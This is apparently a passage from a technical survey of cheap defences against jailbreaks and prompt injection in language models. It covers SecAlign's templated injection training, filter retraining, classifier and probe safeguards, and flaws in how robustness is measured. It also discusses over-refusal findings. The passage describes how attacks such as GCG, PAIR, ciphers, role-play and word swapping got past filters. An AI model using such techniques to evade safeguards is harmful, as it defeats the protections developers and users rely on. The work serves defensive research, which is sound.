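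The protection depends heavily on how λ is set. In a separate comparison using CAPO on Mistral, attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time with λ fixed at 5, which is worse than CAPO without reweighting. Learning λ reduced the rate to 36.9%, and calculating λ for each batch reduced it to 20.6%. Raising ρ too far also weakened the protection, apparently because a few difficult examples dominated training.

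WARDEN can only reweight attacks that the program has already generated, so it doesn't fill gaps in the list of prompts. The experiments also leave out PAIR, the rewriting attack that exposed CAT's main weakness. A defender who already runs CAPO or CAT can try WARDEN with little downside, but should still look for a wider range of prompts.

### Public collections

Defenders can get prompts most easily from public collections. HarmBench and AdvBench, another widely used set, supply harmful requests, and other collections supply human-written jailbreaks. Defenders who start from plain requests still have to generate the attacks. DAT, for example, needed 100,000 generated candidates for only 100 HarmBench behaviours.

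Using a jailbreak collection would avoid more of the search for attacks, but some of its prompts may no longer work. DAT's poor results with ineffective prompts suggest that defenders should first run each prompt on their own model and discard any that don't work. By the estimate used for DAT, running and judging 10,000 short prompts would take about seven minutes on one processor. This filtering couldn't add strategies that the collection lacks.

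A defender who trains on a public collection needs a separate one for testing. The training data for circuit breakers included XSTest, so the method's XSTest score of 67% in the DAT comparison may not carry over to other harmless requests.

### Templated attacks against prompt injection

For some attacks, the defender can build training examples by joining pieces of text. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model processes, such as a web page or a document. The model should follow the developer's instruction and ignore the hidden one, whatever it asks for. A program can therefore label examples without judging whether they are harmful.

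*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) builds its training examples from Cleaned Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers that contains no attacks. For each example that includes material to process, it picks a second example at random and adds that example's instruction to the end of the material. In 10% of cases, it also inserts a fake reply to the first instruction, as if the model had already finished the task. The dataset's answer to the first instruction becomes the good reply g, and its answer to the second becomes the bad reply b.

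The model then learns to prefer g through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of replies. With p₀ for the original model's probabilities and x for the attacked input, the loss is

−log σ( β · log[p(g | x)/p₀(g | x)] − β · log[p(b | x)/p₀(b | x)] )

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

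Training Llama 7B took two hours on four A100s, or eight GPU-hours, with LoRA updating less than 0.5% of the weights. GCG took over 30 minutes per example, so it could have found at most 16 attacks in eight GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that running GCG inside the training loop would take thousands of GPU-hours even for this small dataset.

The next table gives the success rate of the strongest attack of each type, tested on 208 examples. The templated attacks resemble those in training but have different wording or markers. The optimised attacks include GCG and two other methods. StruQ is an earlier defence that trains on similar templated examples but rewards only the good reply.

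| Model | Templated, no defence | Templated, StruQ | Templated, SecAlign | Optimised, no defence | Optimised, StruQ | Optimised, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 59% | 2% | 0% | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 51% | 0% | 0% | 97% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama 7B | 75% | 0.5% | 0% | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 4% | 0% | 95% | 41% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 43% | 9% |

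StruQ nearly eliminated the templated attacks but often failed against optimised ones. SecAlign used the same kind of training data and did far better, so much of the improvement must come from also penalising the bad reply. The amount of data mattered less, since SecAlign with 20% of the training examples still had a lower attack success rate than StruQ with all of them.

The preference method affects both robustness and the compute needed for training. On Llama 7B, DPO took 8 GPU-hours and left GCG's success rate at 15%. KTO lowered the rate to 9% but took 40 GPU-hours, while ORPO took 6 GPU-hours and left it at 34%. DPO looks like the best of the three for most defenders with little compute.

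SecAlign worked less well against attacks that differed from its training examples, which always have the injection at the end. In a separate test with 9,100 injected tasks, attacks at the end succeeded 6.5% of the time and attacks at the beginning 11%, compared with 64% and 55% for the undefended model. Placing injections at random positions during training would require no extra compute and might reduce this gap. SecAlign also requires a clear separation between instructions and other material, and it doesn't protect against jailbreaks.

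*May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes SecAlign as stopping almost all GCG injections, but presents attacks tailored to a model's architecture that break fine-tuned defences. The low success rates in the table therefore apply only to the attacks that Chen and colleagues tried, and an adaptive attacker may do much better. Chen's team doesn't regard SecAlign as a complete defence on its own. They later used an improved version to build Meta SecAlign, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters.

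### Retraining after a few new attacks

A defender can respond quickly to new attacks instead of trying to anticipate every one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection a single observed example of each jailbreak strategy can give. They retrained a separate filter that checks prompts before they reach the chatbot, so the chatbot didn't change.

The researchers used six jailbreak strategies, including PAIR, many-shot prompts and requests written in code. For each strategy, Llama 3.1 70B made 1,000 attempts to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They then used LoRA to train Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts. They set the filter's threshold so that the system's refusal rate on the training data stayed the same.

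Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per prompt, the usual estimate is about 2.3 processor-hours to write the variants and about 1.1 to train the filter. The 70-billion-parameter model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a small defender would probably rent access to it. A smaller generator might be enough, since moving from the weakest to the strongest one tested reduced the attack success rate by only about 40%.

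On average across GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the retrained filter cut the success rate of the observed strategies by 99.6% and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. One of these variants used Morse code after the filter had trained on other codes. Much of this protection came from the generated examples. On the two kinds of test combined, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the filter trained only on copies of the observed jailbreaks, and 1.3% of the time when it trained on examples from 1,000 generation attempts per strategy.

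A simpler defence blocks prompts that match text patterns written by a language model. It also worked well on the observed strategies but did much worse on the variants, so a defender who tested it only on repeats of known attacks would overestimate how well it works.

Peng and colleagues tested the filter only on strategies it had already seen, including the variants. They didn't test it on an entirely new strategy, which is the case DAT is meant to prepare for. They also assume that the defender can detect a successful jailbreak afterwards, which requires monitoring that a small developer may not have. Because the defense adapts only after an attack has worked, it offers little protection where a single harmful reply could do serious damage.

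The filter also uses compute on every prompt, whereas adversarial training of the chatbot adds compute only during training. If both models have 8 billion parameters, checking every prompt roughly doubles the compute needed to read it. The filter protects only a service that the defender controls, because anyone who downloads the chatbot's weights can run it without the filter. But for a small developer who runs such a service and can monitor it, retraining the filter for a few hours after each new attack is one of the cheapest defences available. The developer can use attacks that get past an adversarially trained model as training examples.

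## Choosing which model to train

Peng and colleagues retrained a filter and left the chatbot unchanged. A defender can plan from the start to retrain a filter instead of the chatbot, and can also choose how large a model to train. Both choices can matter as much as the training method.

### Size without adversarial training

Without adversarial training, larger models are not reliably harder to attack. Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers that had been trained only on their ordinary task. On film reviews, a short GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were just as inconsistent.

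The results were more consistent for the chat versions of Qwen2.5, where each larger model resisted GCG better than the next smaller one. Their developer had already trained them to refuse harmful requests, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training. If they are right, a larger model mostly helps defenders who also train for robustness.

### Fewer rounds but more compute

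Five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, but more FLOPs.

The table gives rough estimates for the full training schedule at three model sizes. The estimates assume 200-token inputs, no stored computation and 10^14 FLOPs per second, as in the earlier examples.

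| Parameters | Rounds | GCG steps | FLOPs | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 60 | 438,000 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 29 minutes |
| 1 billion | 8 | 63,000 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 9 hours |
| 11.6 billion | 5 | 42,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 70 hours |

The smallest model goes through 12 times as many rounds as the largest but uses less than a hundredth of the compute. The difference in running time would be smaller, because such a small model can't use a modern processor's full capacity.

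Large models' advantage per round may also be smaller than it looks. The program spreads the increase in search length over the planned number of rounds. By the fifth round, the largest model is training on attacks from 64-step searches, while the smallest, with 55 rounds left, is training on attacks from searches of about 13 steps. Over the first five rounds, the largest model's attacks get nearly four times as much search as the smallest's. Some of its apparently faster learning could therefore come from better training examples.

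For a defender with a small budget, these results favour the smallest model that can do the job, trained for more rounds. How small that is depends on the task. Before any attack, the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of emails correctly and the largest 99%, so a larger model makes a spam filter barely more accurate. On film reviews, the figures were 86% and 96%. Size matters even more for a chatbot. The smallest Qwen2.5 chat model, with 0.5 billion parameters, refused 56% of plainly harmful requests, and only the models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90%.

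### How many rounds to run

The first rounds of adversarial training bring the largest drop in attack success. They also take the least compute, because their searches are short. In a five-round run, the first two rounds account for about a quarter of the search steps, and the last round for almost a third. On spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of a model's pretraining compute cut the success rate of one fairly weak attack from 50% to below 10%.

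In the curves that Howe and colleagues plot, attack success keeps falling with more rounds of training, so there is no obvious point at which to stop. However, each time the compute an attacker needs doubles, the training compute must more than double. A sensible rule is to stop when the model reaches a target chosen in advance, such as a 5% success rate for an attack of a certain length. The program saves a copy of the model after every round, so trying this rule takes no extra training.

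A defender who expects to stop early should plan a short run instead of abandoning a long one. Stopping a 60-round plan after two rounds would leave the model trained only on weak attacks, from searches of at most 10 steps, and the low success rate of those attacks would be misleading. Two rounds of a five-round plan include searches of up to 30 steps.

### Attack strings in other places

Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers against adversarial strings at the end of the prompt, then tested them with the string elsewhere. When the string came 90% of the way through the text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection on the spam task. The smaller models improved much more slowly against the moved string with further training, and some stopped improving. Extra rounds strengthened those models only against the exact attack used in training.

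The protection failed at every model size when the string was at the start. Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed, but the failure was large.

The size a model needs for this kind of transfer seems to depend on how hard the task is. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 classifier resisted the moved string on spam, but not on the harmlessness task. When Howe and colleagues kept the string's position and changed the search method from GCG to BEAST, protection learned from GCG carried over about equally well in small and large models.

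Training a larger model therefore takes a lot of compute for a limited kind of generalisation. Putting the string in different places during training, which Howe and colleagues didn't try, would probably achieve more for a defender with little compute, although the searches would take longer.

### Training a classifier to guard the chatbot

These results apply most directly to safety filters, which only have to recognise harmful text and can therefore be much smaller than a chatbot.

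The best-documented filters come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put two classifiers around Claude to detect information that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checks the user's input. The other checks the reply as Claude generates it and can stop it at any token.

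The researchers had first tried fine-tuning the chatbot on successful attacks, but the protection didn't carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. For the classifiers, they replaced the search for attacks with data written by language models:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content in plain language.
2. A model without safety training wrote requests and replies for every category.
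3. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks.
4. The classifiers trained on the results, along with ordinary harmless text from contractors.

No step involves a gradient search, and the developer can use the same data for any classifier. Including the harmless categories improved robustness by over 40% at a fixed rate of false alarms. Weak attack examples could make a classifier worse, much as ineffective prompts did in distributional adversarial training.

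Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice known as red teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Around 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. Nobody found such a jailbreak, although in nine reports attackers got more than six answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of real traffic, too much for a public service.

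Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons only. In automated tests with new jailbreaks, these classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%. They refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, based on Anthropic's prices. The low refusal rate partly reflects the narrow subject. A similar system covering the prototype's wider range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. The chemistry version also wrongly blocked 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions.

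Size also matters when choosing a classifier. When Sharma and colleagues trained five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more jailbreaks, and at equal robustness they generally made fewer mistakes on difficult chemistry. A small developer can save compute by training a smaller classifier but should expect more errors on specialised subjects.

### Reusing the chatbot's own hidden states

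A chatbot has already computed its hidden states by the time it writes a token, so a classifier that reads them needs very little extra work. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. The simplest kind estimates the chance of harm at token t as

p = σ(W·h_t + b)

where h_t joins together the hidden states from the chosen layers, and W and b are the only trained parameters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 377,000 FLOPs per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion.

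Training a probe on whole conversations is difficult because a conversation labelled harmful may begin innocently. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens and weight the loss most heavily where the score is highest. The probe can then treat the innocent opening as harmless without penalty, and one odd token is less likely to trigger a false alarm. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The probe needed only a quarter of the training data, and more didn't help. But the attackers in those exchanges weren't trying to fool this probe.

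The full system screens every exchange with the probe and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which judges the reply together with the request. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
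|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large because the probe passed on only about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The evidence that the last system is also the most robust is much weaker. At the rate found for the system above it, 198,000 attempts would uncover one or two vulnerabilities on average, so finding one doesn't show which system is more robust. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude.

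Other groups have found that probes work on smaller models. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a set of probes with 12.6 million parameters for a chatbot with 8 billion. The probes ran in under a millisecond and needed no separate processor. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) reuses a component that some chatbots already have for generating text faster. On prompts in many languages, its small probes matched or beat specialised safety classifiers with 8 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes outperformed much larger language models acting as monitors. These results suggest that a useful classifier needn't be large, but good scores on a fixed set of prompts don't show how well a probe would hold up against someone trying to fool it.

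### One-off costs and running costs

Since a filter uses compute on every exchange, with enough traffic it becomes more expensive than adversarial training, which a developer pays for once per model. If A is the compute for adversarially training the chatbot, B the compute for training the filter and q the filter's compute per exchange, the two cost the same after

n = (A − B) / q

exchanges. The example below is for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters and exchanges of 1,000 tokens. The separate classifier has 1 billion parameters. The defender uses the chatbot, or a model of the same size, to write 20,000 training examples, then trains the filter on them once. For A, the table uses the measured times from earlier sections, 13.3 GPU-hours for CAT and 128 for R2D2. The rest are estimates at 10^14 FLOPs per second.

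| Filter | Training (B) | Time per exchange (q) | Break-even with CAT | Break-even with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on every exchange | 1.1 GPU-hours | 0.02 seconds | 2.2 million exchanges | 23 million |
| Probe, then classifier on 5.5% | 1.9 GPU-hours | 0.0011 seconds | 37 million | 410 million |
| Probe alone | 1.6 GPU-hours | 0.000003 seconds | 16 billion | 170 billion |

A service with 6,000 exchanges a day would take a year to reach 2.2 million exchanges. With a probe in front of the classifier, it would take about 17 years, and with a probe alone the running cost is negligible.

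The break-even point comes sooner when conversations are long. In a sample of Claude traffic that Sharma and colleagues used, the average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. At that length, running the classifier on every exchange would use more compute than CAT after about 110,000 exchanges.

Filters have two advantages that the table doesn't show. A developer who replaces the chatbot has to repeat the adversarial training, but can keep using a separate classifier with the new model. (A probe can't be reused this way, because it depends on the old model's hidden states.) Also, a small service often rents a processor that is idle for part of the day, and running the classifier on it adds no cost if the classifier fits in memory. However, generating the training examples would probably take longer than estimated, because writing text one token at a time uses a processor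 inefficiently.

The calculation compares only how much compute each option uses. No experiment has measured how well a CAT-trained chatbot and a filtered one of the same size resist the same attackers, so a defender can't conclude that the option that uses less compute at a given level of traffic is the better one.

### What a filter leaves exposed

Attackers can target the filter itself. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of its first system to the public for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams got through all eight levels, one of them with a single universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and swapping harmful words for innocent ones. Expert attackers later found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade too, though Cunningham and colleagues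 say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Counting only universal jailbreaks is also a lenient test of a defense. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak that gets a model to answer only some of the forbidden questions would still show a worrying gap. Anthropic counts only universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker needs reliable help with nearly all of them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a developer worried about a single harmful reply, such as a convincing fraudulent email.

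Getting past a filter can make the chatbot less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up a request and disguise the reply. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the score less.

Probes may be harder to evade, because someone using a chat window can't see the hidden states. Anthropic also argues that hidden states are much harder to manipulate than replies. That claim needs more testing, since Yu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks do shift the hidden states of harmful requests. An attacker with a copy of the model could train a similar probe and search for prompts that both evade that probe and jailbreak the chatbot.

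A filter also adds software that can fail. During the first red-teaming programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a bug that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered.

Adversarial training still makes text jailbreaks harder when a chatbot's weights are public, because its effects are in the weights themselves. A classifier or a probe does not protect such a chatbot.

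## Testing whether a cheaper defence holds

A defender who has saved compute on training needs to know how much protection is left. Published attack success rates are a poor guide, because researchers usually choose the attacks and settings for testing their own defences. Careful testing also takes compute, sometimes more than low-compute adversarial training does.

### Why a cheap defence can look strong

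A low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported failure rates near zero. They also note that image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks soon failed, and that classifiers became robust only when the search for attacks was part of the training loop. Savings that remove the search, such as training on templated attacks, are therefore more suspect than savings that make it faster.

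A standard attack can also fail simply because the model avoids the opening words that the attack targets. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with words like "Sure, here is". Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how likely various models were to begin that way when answering a harmless programming request. The probability was extremely low for models trained with CAT, LAT and circuit breakers, probably because their training data had taught them to avoid such openings. This may account for some of their resistance to GCG, and a search aimed at a different opening might succeed more often.

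Testing each request only once hides another weakness. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of complying with every harmful request, and another always complies with 2% of requests and never with the rest. Both have an ASR of 2% on a single attempt. After 100 attempts per request, the first model's ASR is 87% and the second's is still 2%. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

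1 − (1 − p)^K

A single-attempt score for one defence can't be compared with a many-attempt score for another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent each unaltered request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at a setting that makes replies very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study with the same requests but a different judge had reported 31% for a single attempt. The 83% is a poor measure of danger, because many of the requests were barely harmful, such as one asking for tips on adult dating apps.

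Automatic judges make errors in both directions. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had marked as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. That sample left out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test, so the result doesn't mean that judges misread half of all replies. But an attack that makes thousands of attempts can still collect many false successes.

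Small judges can also miss successful attacks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) asked several models to sort the same 900 replies into four classes, including "comply" and "evasive". Llama 3.1 8B put none of them in the "comply" class, while a stronger judge put 128 there. The two still agreed on 78% of replies, because most were obvious refusals. A defender who used the smaller judge could have reported a perfect defence, and the 78% agreement would have made the judge look accurate.

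Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make one look safer. If α is the true success rate, t the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is on average

tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both models actually succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The formula gives these rates for t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on one model, and t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 on the other. Adversarial training changes how a model writes, so it can easily change t and f. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change of style alone could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

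Finally, a model can get a low ASR by refusing too much. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to safety training, where the model learns to refuse in response to harmless wording that appears in harmful requests. But refusing more doesn't reliably make a model safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless requests and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones.

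### Plotting success against the attacker's compute

Most tests report the attack success rate (ASR) after a fixed number of attempts or search steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead plot ASR against the compute the attacker has used. For each step limit, they calculate the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average FLOPs used per request up to that limit. An attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so easy requests add little to the average.

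Their main summary figure is compute to 50% risk, the average compute per request at the first step limit where at least half the attacks have succeeded:

C₅₀ = min over λ of { C(λ) : R(λ) ≥ 0.5 }

Here λ is the step limit, C(λ) is the average compute, and R(λ) is the success rate. If the success rate never reaches 50% within the test, C₅₀ counts as infinite.

The invented example below compares two defences on ten requests each. Every attack step takes 20 trillion FLOPs (TFLOPs).

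| Step limit | Defence A, success | Defence A, average TFLOPs | Defence B, success | Defence B, average TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 34 | 10% | 40 |
| 4 | 60% | 54 | 20% | 76 |
| 6 | 60% | 70 | 30% | 108 |
| 8 | 60% | 86 | 50% | 136 |
| 10 | 60% | 102 | 60% | 156 |

A test that reported only the result after ten steps would give both defences an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. But an attacker needs 34 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk against A and 136 against B, four times as much. A defender can measure this compute for a model before and after adversarial training to calculate how much each GPU-hour of training adds to it.

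### Results for ten models

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models with GCG, PAIR and the template attack, allowing up to ten steps per request. The table shows the HarmBench results for eight of the models. The Tulu 3 family has published versions from each stage of training: the base model, supervised fine-tuning on example replies (SFT), DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR).

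| Model | C₅₀ in TFLOPs, GCG | C₅₀, PAIR | C₅₀, templates | ASR after ten steps, GCG | ASR, PAIR | ASR, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59 | 11 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | not reached | not reached | 52 | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 521 | 80 | 41 | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 504 | 72 | 26 | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
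| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31 | 21 | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B, SafeRL | 189 | 45 | 25 | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Later stages of training undid part of the protection that Tulu 3 had gained from SFT. The template attack's success rate rose from 50% after SFT to 90% after RLVR, and the compute it needed to reach 50% risk halved. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewards for correct answers did little to encourage refusals. A defender who fine-tunes a model for other tasks after adversarial training should therefore test its defences again.

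SafeRL, a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language, held up better than the original model against PAIR but much worse against GCG, whose attack success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Testing SafeRL only on the kind of attack used in its training would not have revealed this weakness to GCG.

From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for template attacks. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each GCG step takes about 15 times as much compute. Most of the 20-fold rise therefore comes from compute per step rather than a longer search. The totals also include running the judge, which has 16 times as many parameters as the smallest target. The judge probably accounts for most of the compute in template attacks on that target, so the 2.8-fold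 rise is smaller than the rise in compute for the attack itself.

The compute needed for an attack also varied with the subject of the request. On SafeRL, template attacks needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk for harassment as for cybercrime. On JailbreakBench, which uses different categories, the range was about threefold. A defence can therefore do well on average over all requests but barely work on one subject.

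### What the FLOP count leaves out

The study ran GCG for only ten steps, though it often runs for 250 or 500, so "not reached" in the table means only that ten steps weren't enough. The study tested no attacks adapted to a particular defence and no models trained with CAT, LAT or R2D2, so its rankings don't show how those methods compare.

Ehghaghi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the same model that labelled no replies compliant in Bin Safi's test, but they gave it different instructions. It had only two labels to choose from and was told to count harmful content wrapped in fiction as unsafe. Success rates reached 100%, so the judge clearly didn't miss every unsafe reply, but it could still have missed more on some models than on others.

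FLOPs are also an incomplete measure of an attacker's effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues mention memory, delays and how much of the work can run in parallel as other factors. The amounts of compute are also tiny. The highest figure in the table, 521 TFLOPs, is about five seconds' work for one processor running at 10^14 FLOPs per second. Requiring five times as much compute would hardly deter anyone with the hardware and skill to run the attack.

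Labour is often the main resource needed for attacks that people write. A FLOP count would leave out nearly all the effort of the participants in Anthropic's red-teaming programme, as well as the work of the people who first wrote the jailbreak templates. Once a template is public, however, the next attacker can copy it in seconds. A defender who asks people to attack a model should record the hours they spend as well as the compute, and note whether a successful prompt also works on other requests.

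### Setting up a fair comparison

A small team can avoid most of these problems by testing the original and defended models side by side with identical settings. Published scores can't replace the test of the original because they depend on the settings used. When Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B with GCG, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across several reasonable combinations of chat format, token filter and numerical precision, and was 47% without a system message. The toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) can save much of the programming. It includes 12 attacks, stores the settings of every run, and counts the compute for finding a prompt separately from the compute for sampling replies. The team should test the version that users will get, with the same compression and system message.

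About 200 harmful requests are enough for a useful first test. If attacks succeed on 5% of requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17% with 40 requests, and from 2.4% to 9% with 200. The team should draw the requests evenly from several subjects and set them aside before training, since a model can look robust because it trained on similar requests. A fixed subset of about 50 is enough for comparing settings during development, as long as the final result comes from the full set. HarmBench and JailbreakBench ranked models almost identically in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, partly because they share some requests, so one is probably enough.

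### Choosing the attacks

The set of attacks should include at least one that differs from anything in the defence's training. The following plan covers the main kinds:

- unaltered requests, sent 50 times each at the randomness setting that users will get
- ready-made templates
- rewriting by another language model, as in PAIR
- short GCG searches on every request, and long ones on 20 requests that resisted the short search
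- at least one attack designed with knowledge of how the defence works

The unaltered requests are the baseline, because an attack that does no better than repeating the request adds nothing. The long searches show how much of the apparent robustness comes from stopping the search early. They can also reveal the kind of sudden collapse in robustness that one-step training causes in image classifiers. If a defence was trained on a standard reply opening, the GCG test should use a different opening. If the team has no time to design its own attack, it should say so and not call the defence robust.

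Attacks that involve chance need several runs. Ehghaghi and colleagues used ten random seeds, which kept the 95% intervals for ASR within about three percentage points. Five seeds would make the intervals about 1.7 times as wide, which is still narrow enough to detect large differences. More seeds reduce the noise from the attack but not the noise from the choice of requests, so they can't make up for a small test set. Training results also vary between runs, as they did with MixAT, so the team should train and test at least two copies of its chosen defence.

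The table estimates how long it takes to test one model, based on scaling the running times that Ehghaghi and colleagues report for a single 48-gigabyte processor. It leaves out the custom attack, whose running time depends on the defence.

| Test | Amount | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered requests | 200 requests, 50 replies each | 2.5 to 5 |
| Templates | 200 requests, up to 10 attempts, 5 seeds | 2.5 to 5 |
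| PAIR | 200 requests, up to 10 attempts, 5 seeds | 2.5 to 5 |
| Short GCG search | 200 requests, 10 steps, 1 seed | 3 to 10 |
| Long GCG search | 20 requests, 250 steps, 1 seed | 7.5 to 25 |
| Harmless requests | 1,250 requests, 1 reply each | less than 1 |

The total is roughly 18 to 50 GPU-hours per model, or 36 to 100 for the original and one defended copy. At $2 an hour, that costs $72 to $200. Testing takes several times as many GPU-hours as one CAT training run. The long GCG search takes the most time, so a team with less money could run it on 10 requests instead of 20. Dropping the templates or PAIR would save little and leave a much larger gap in the testing.

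For every attack, the team should plot success rate against compute, separately for each subject. If a curve never reaches 50%, the team can compare the compute needed to reach a lower rate, such as 10%. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that an attacker who samples more replies per prompt can match the usual approach with as little as a hundredth of the compute. A curve based on one reply per prompt may therefore greatly overstate the compute an attack needs.

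### Checking the judge

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 replies by hand, which takes an afternoon. The sample should include replies that the judge flagged and replies that it passed, for both models. Suppose the judge flags 10% of the defended model's replies. A person agrees with 30 of 50 flagged replies and finds 2 harmful ones among 50 that the judge passed. The corrected share is then

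0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 9.6%

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out here. Correcting only for false alarms, as Schwinn and colleagues do, would have given 6%. The corrected figure is still rough because so few replies were hand-checked, but the check would reveal a judge that is much stricter on one model than on the other.

Bin Safi's check takes even less work. The team counts how often the judge uses each label and looks more closely if one hardly ever appears. A second judge also helps, although agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which several judges agreed almost unanimously but people disagreed with them. When an attack makes many attempts, the team should collect several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first, because a single one may well be a false alarm.

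### Checking usefulness

Testing for over-refusal takes little compute because each harmless request needs only one reply. XSTest has 250 such requests, and the harder part of OR-Bench has about 1,000, though Beyer and colleagues consider some of OR-Bench's requests ambiguous. But 250 requests are too few to reliably detect small differences between models. Beyer and colleagues give the example of two commercial models that answered 232 and 222 of the XSTest requests, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

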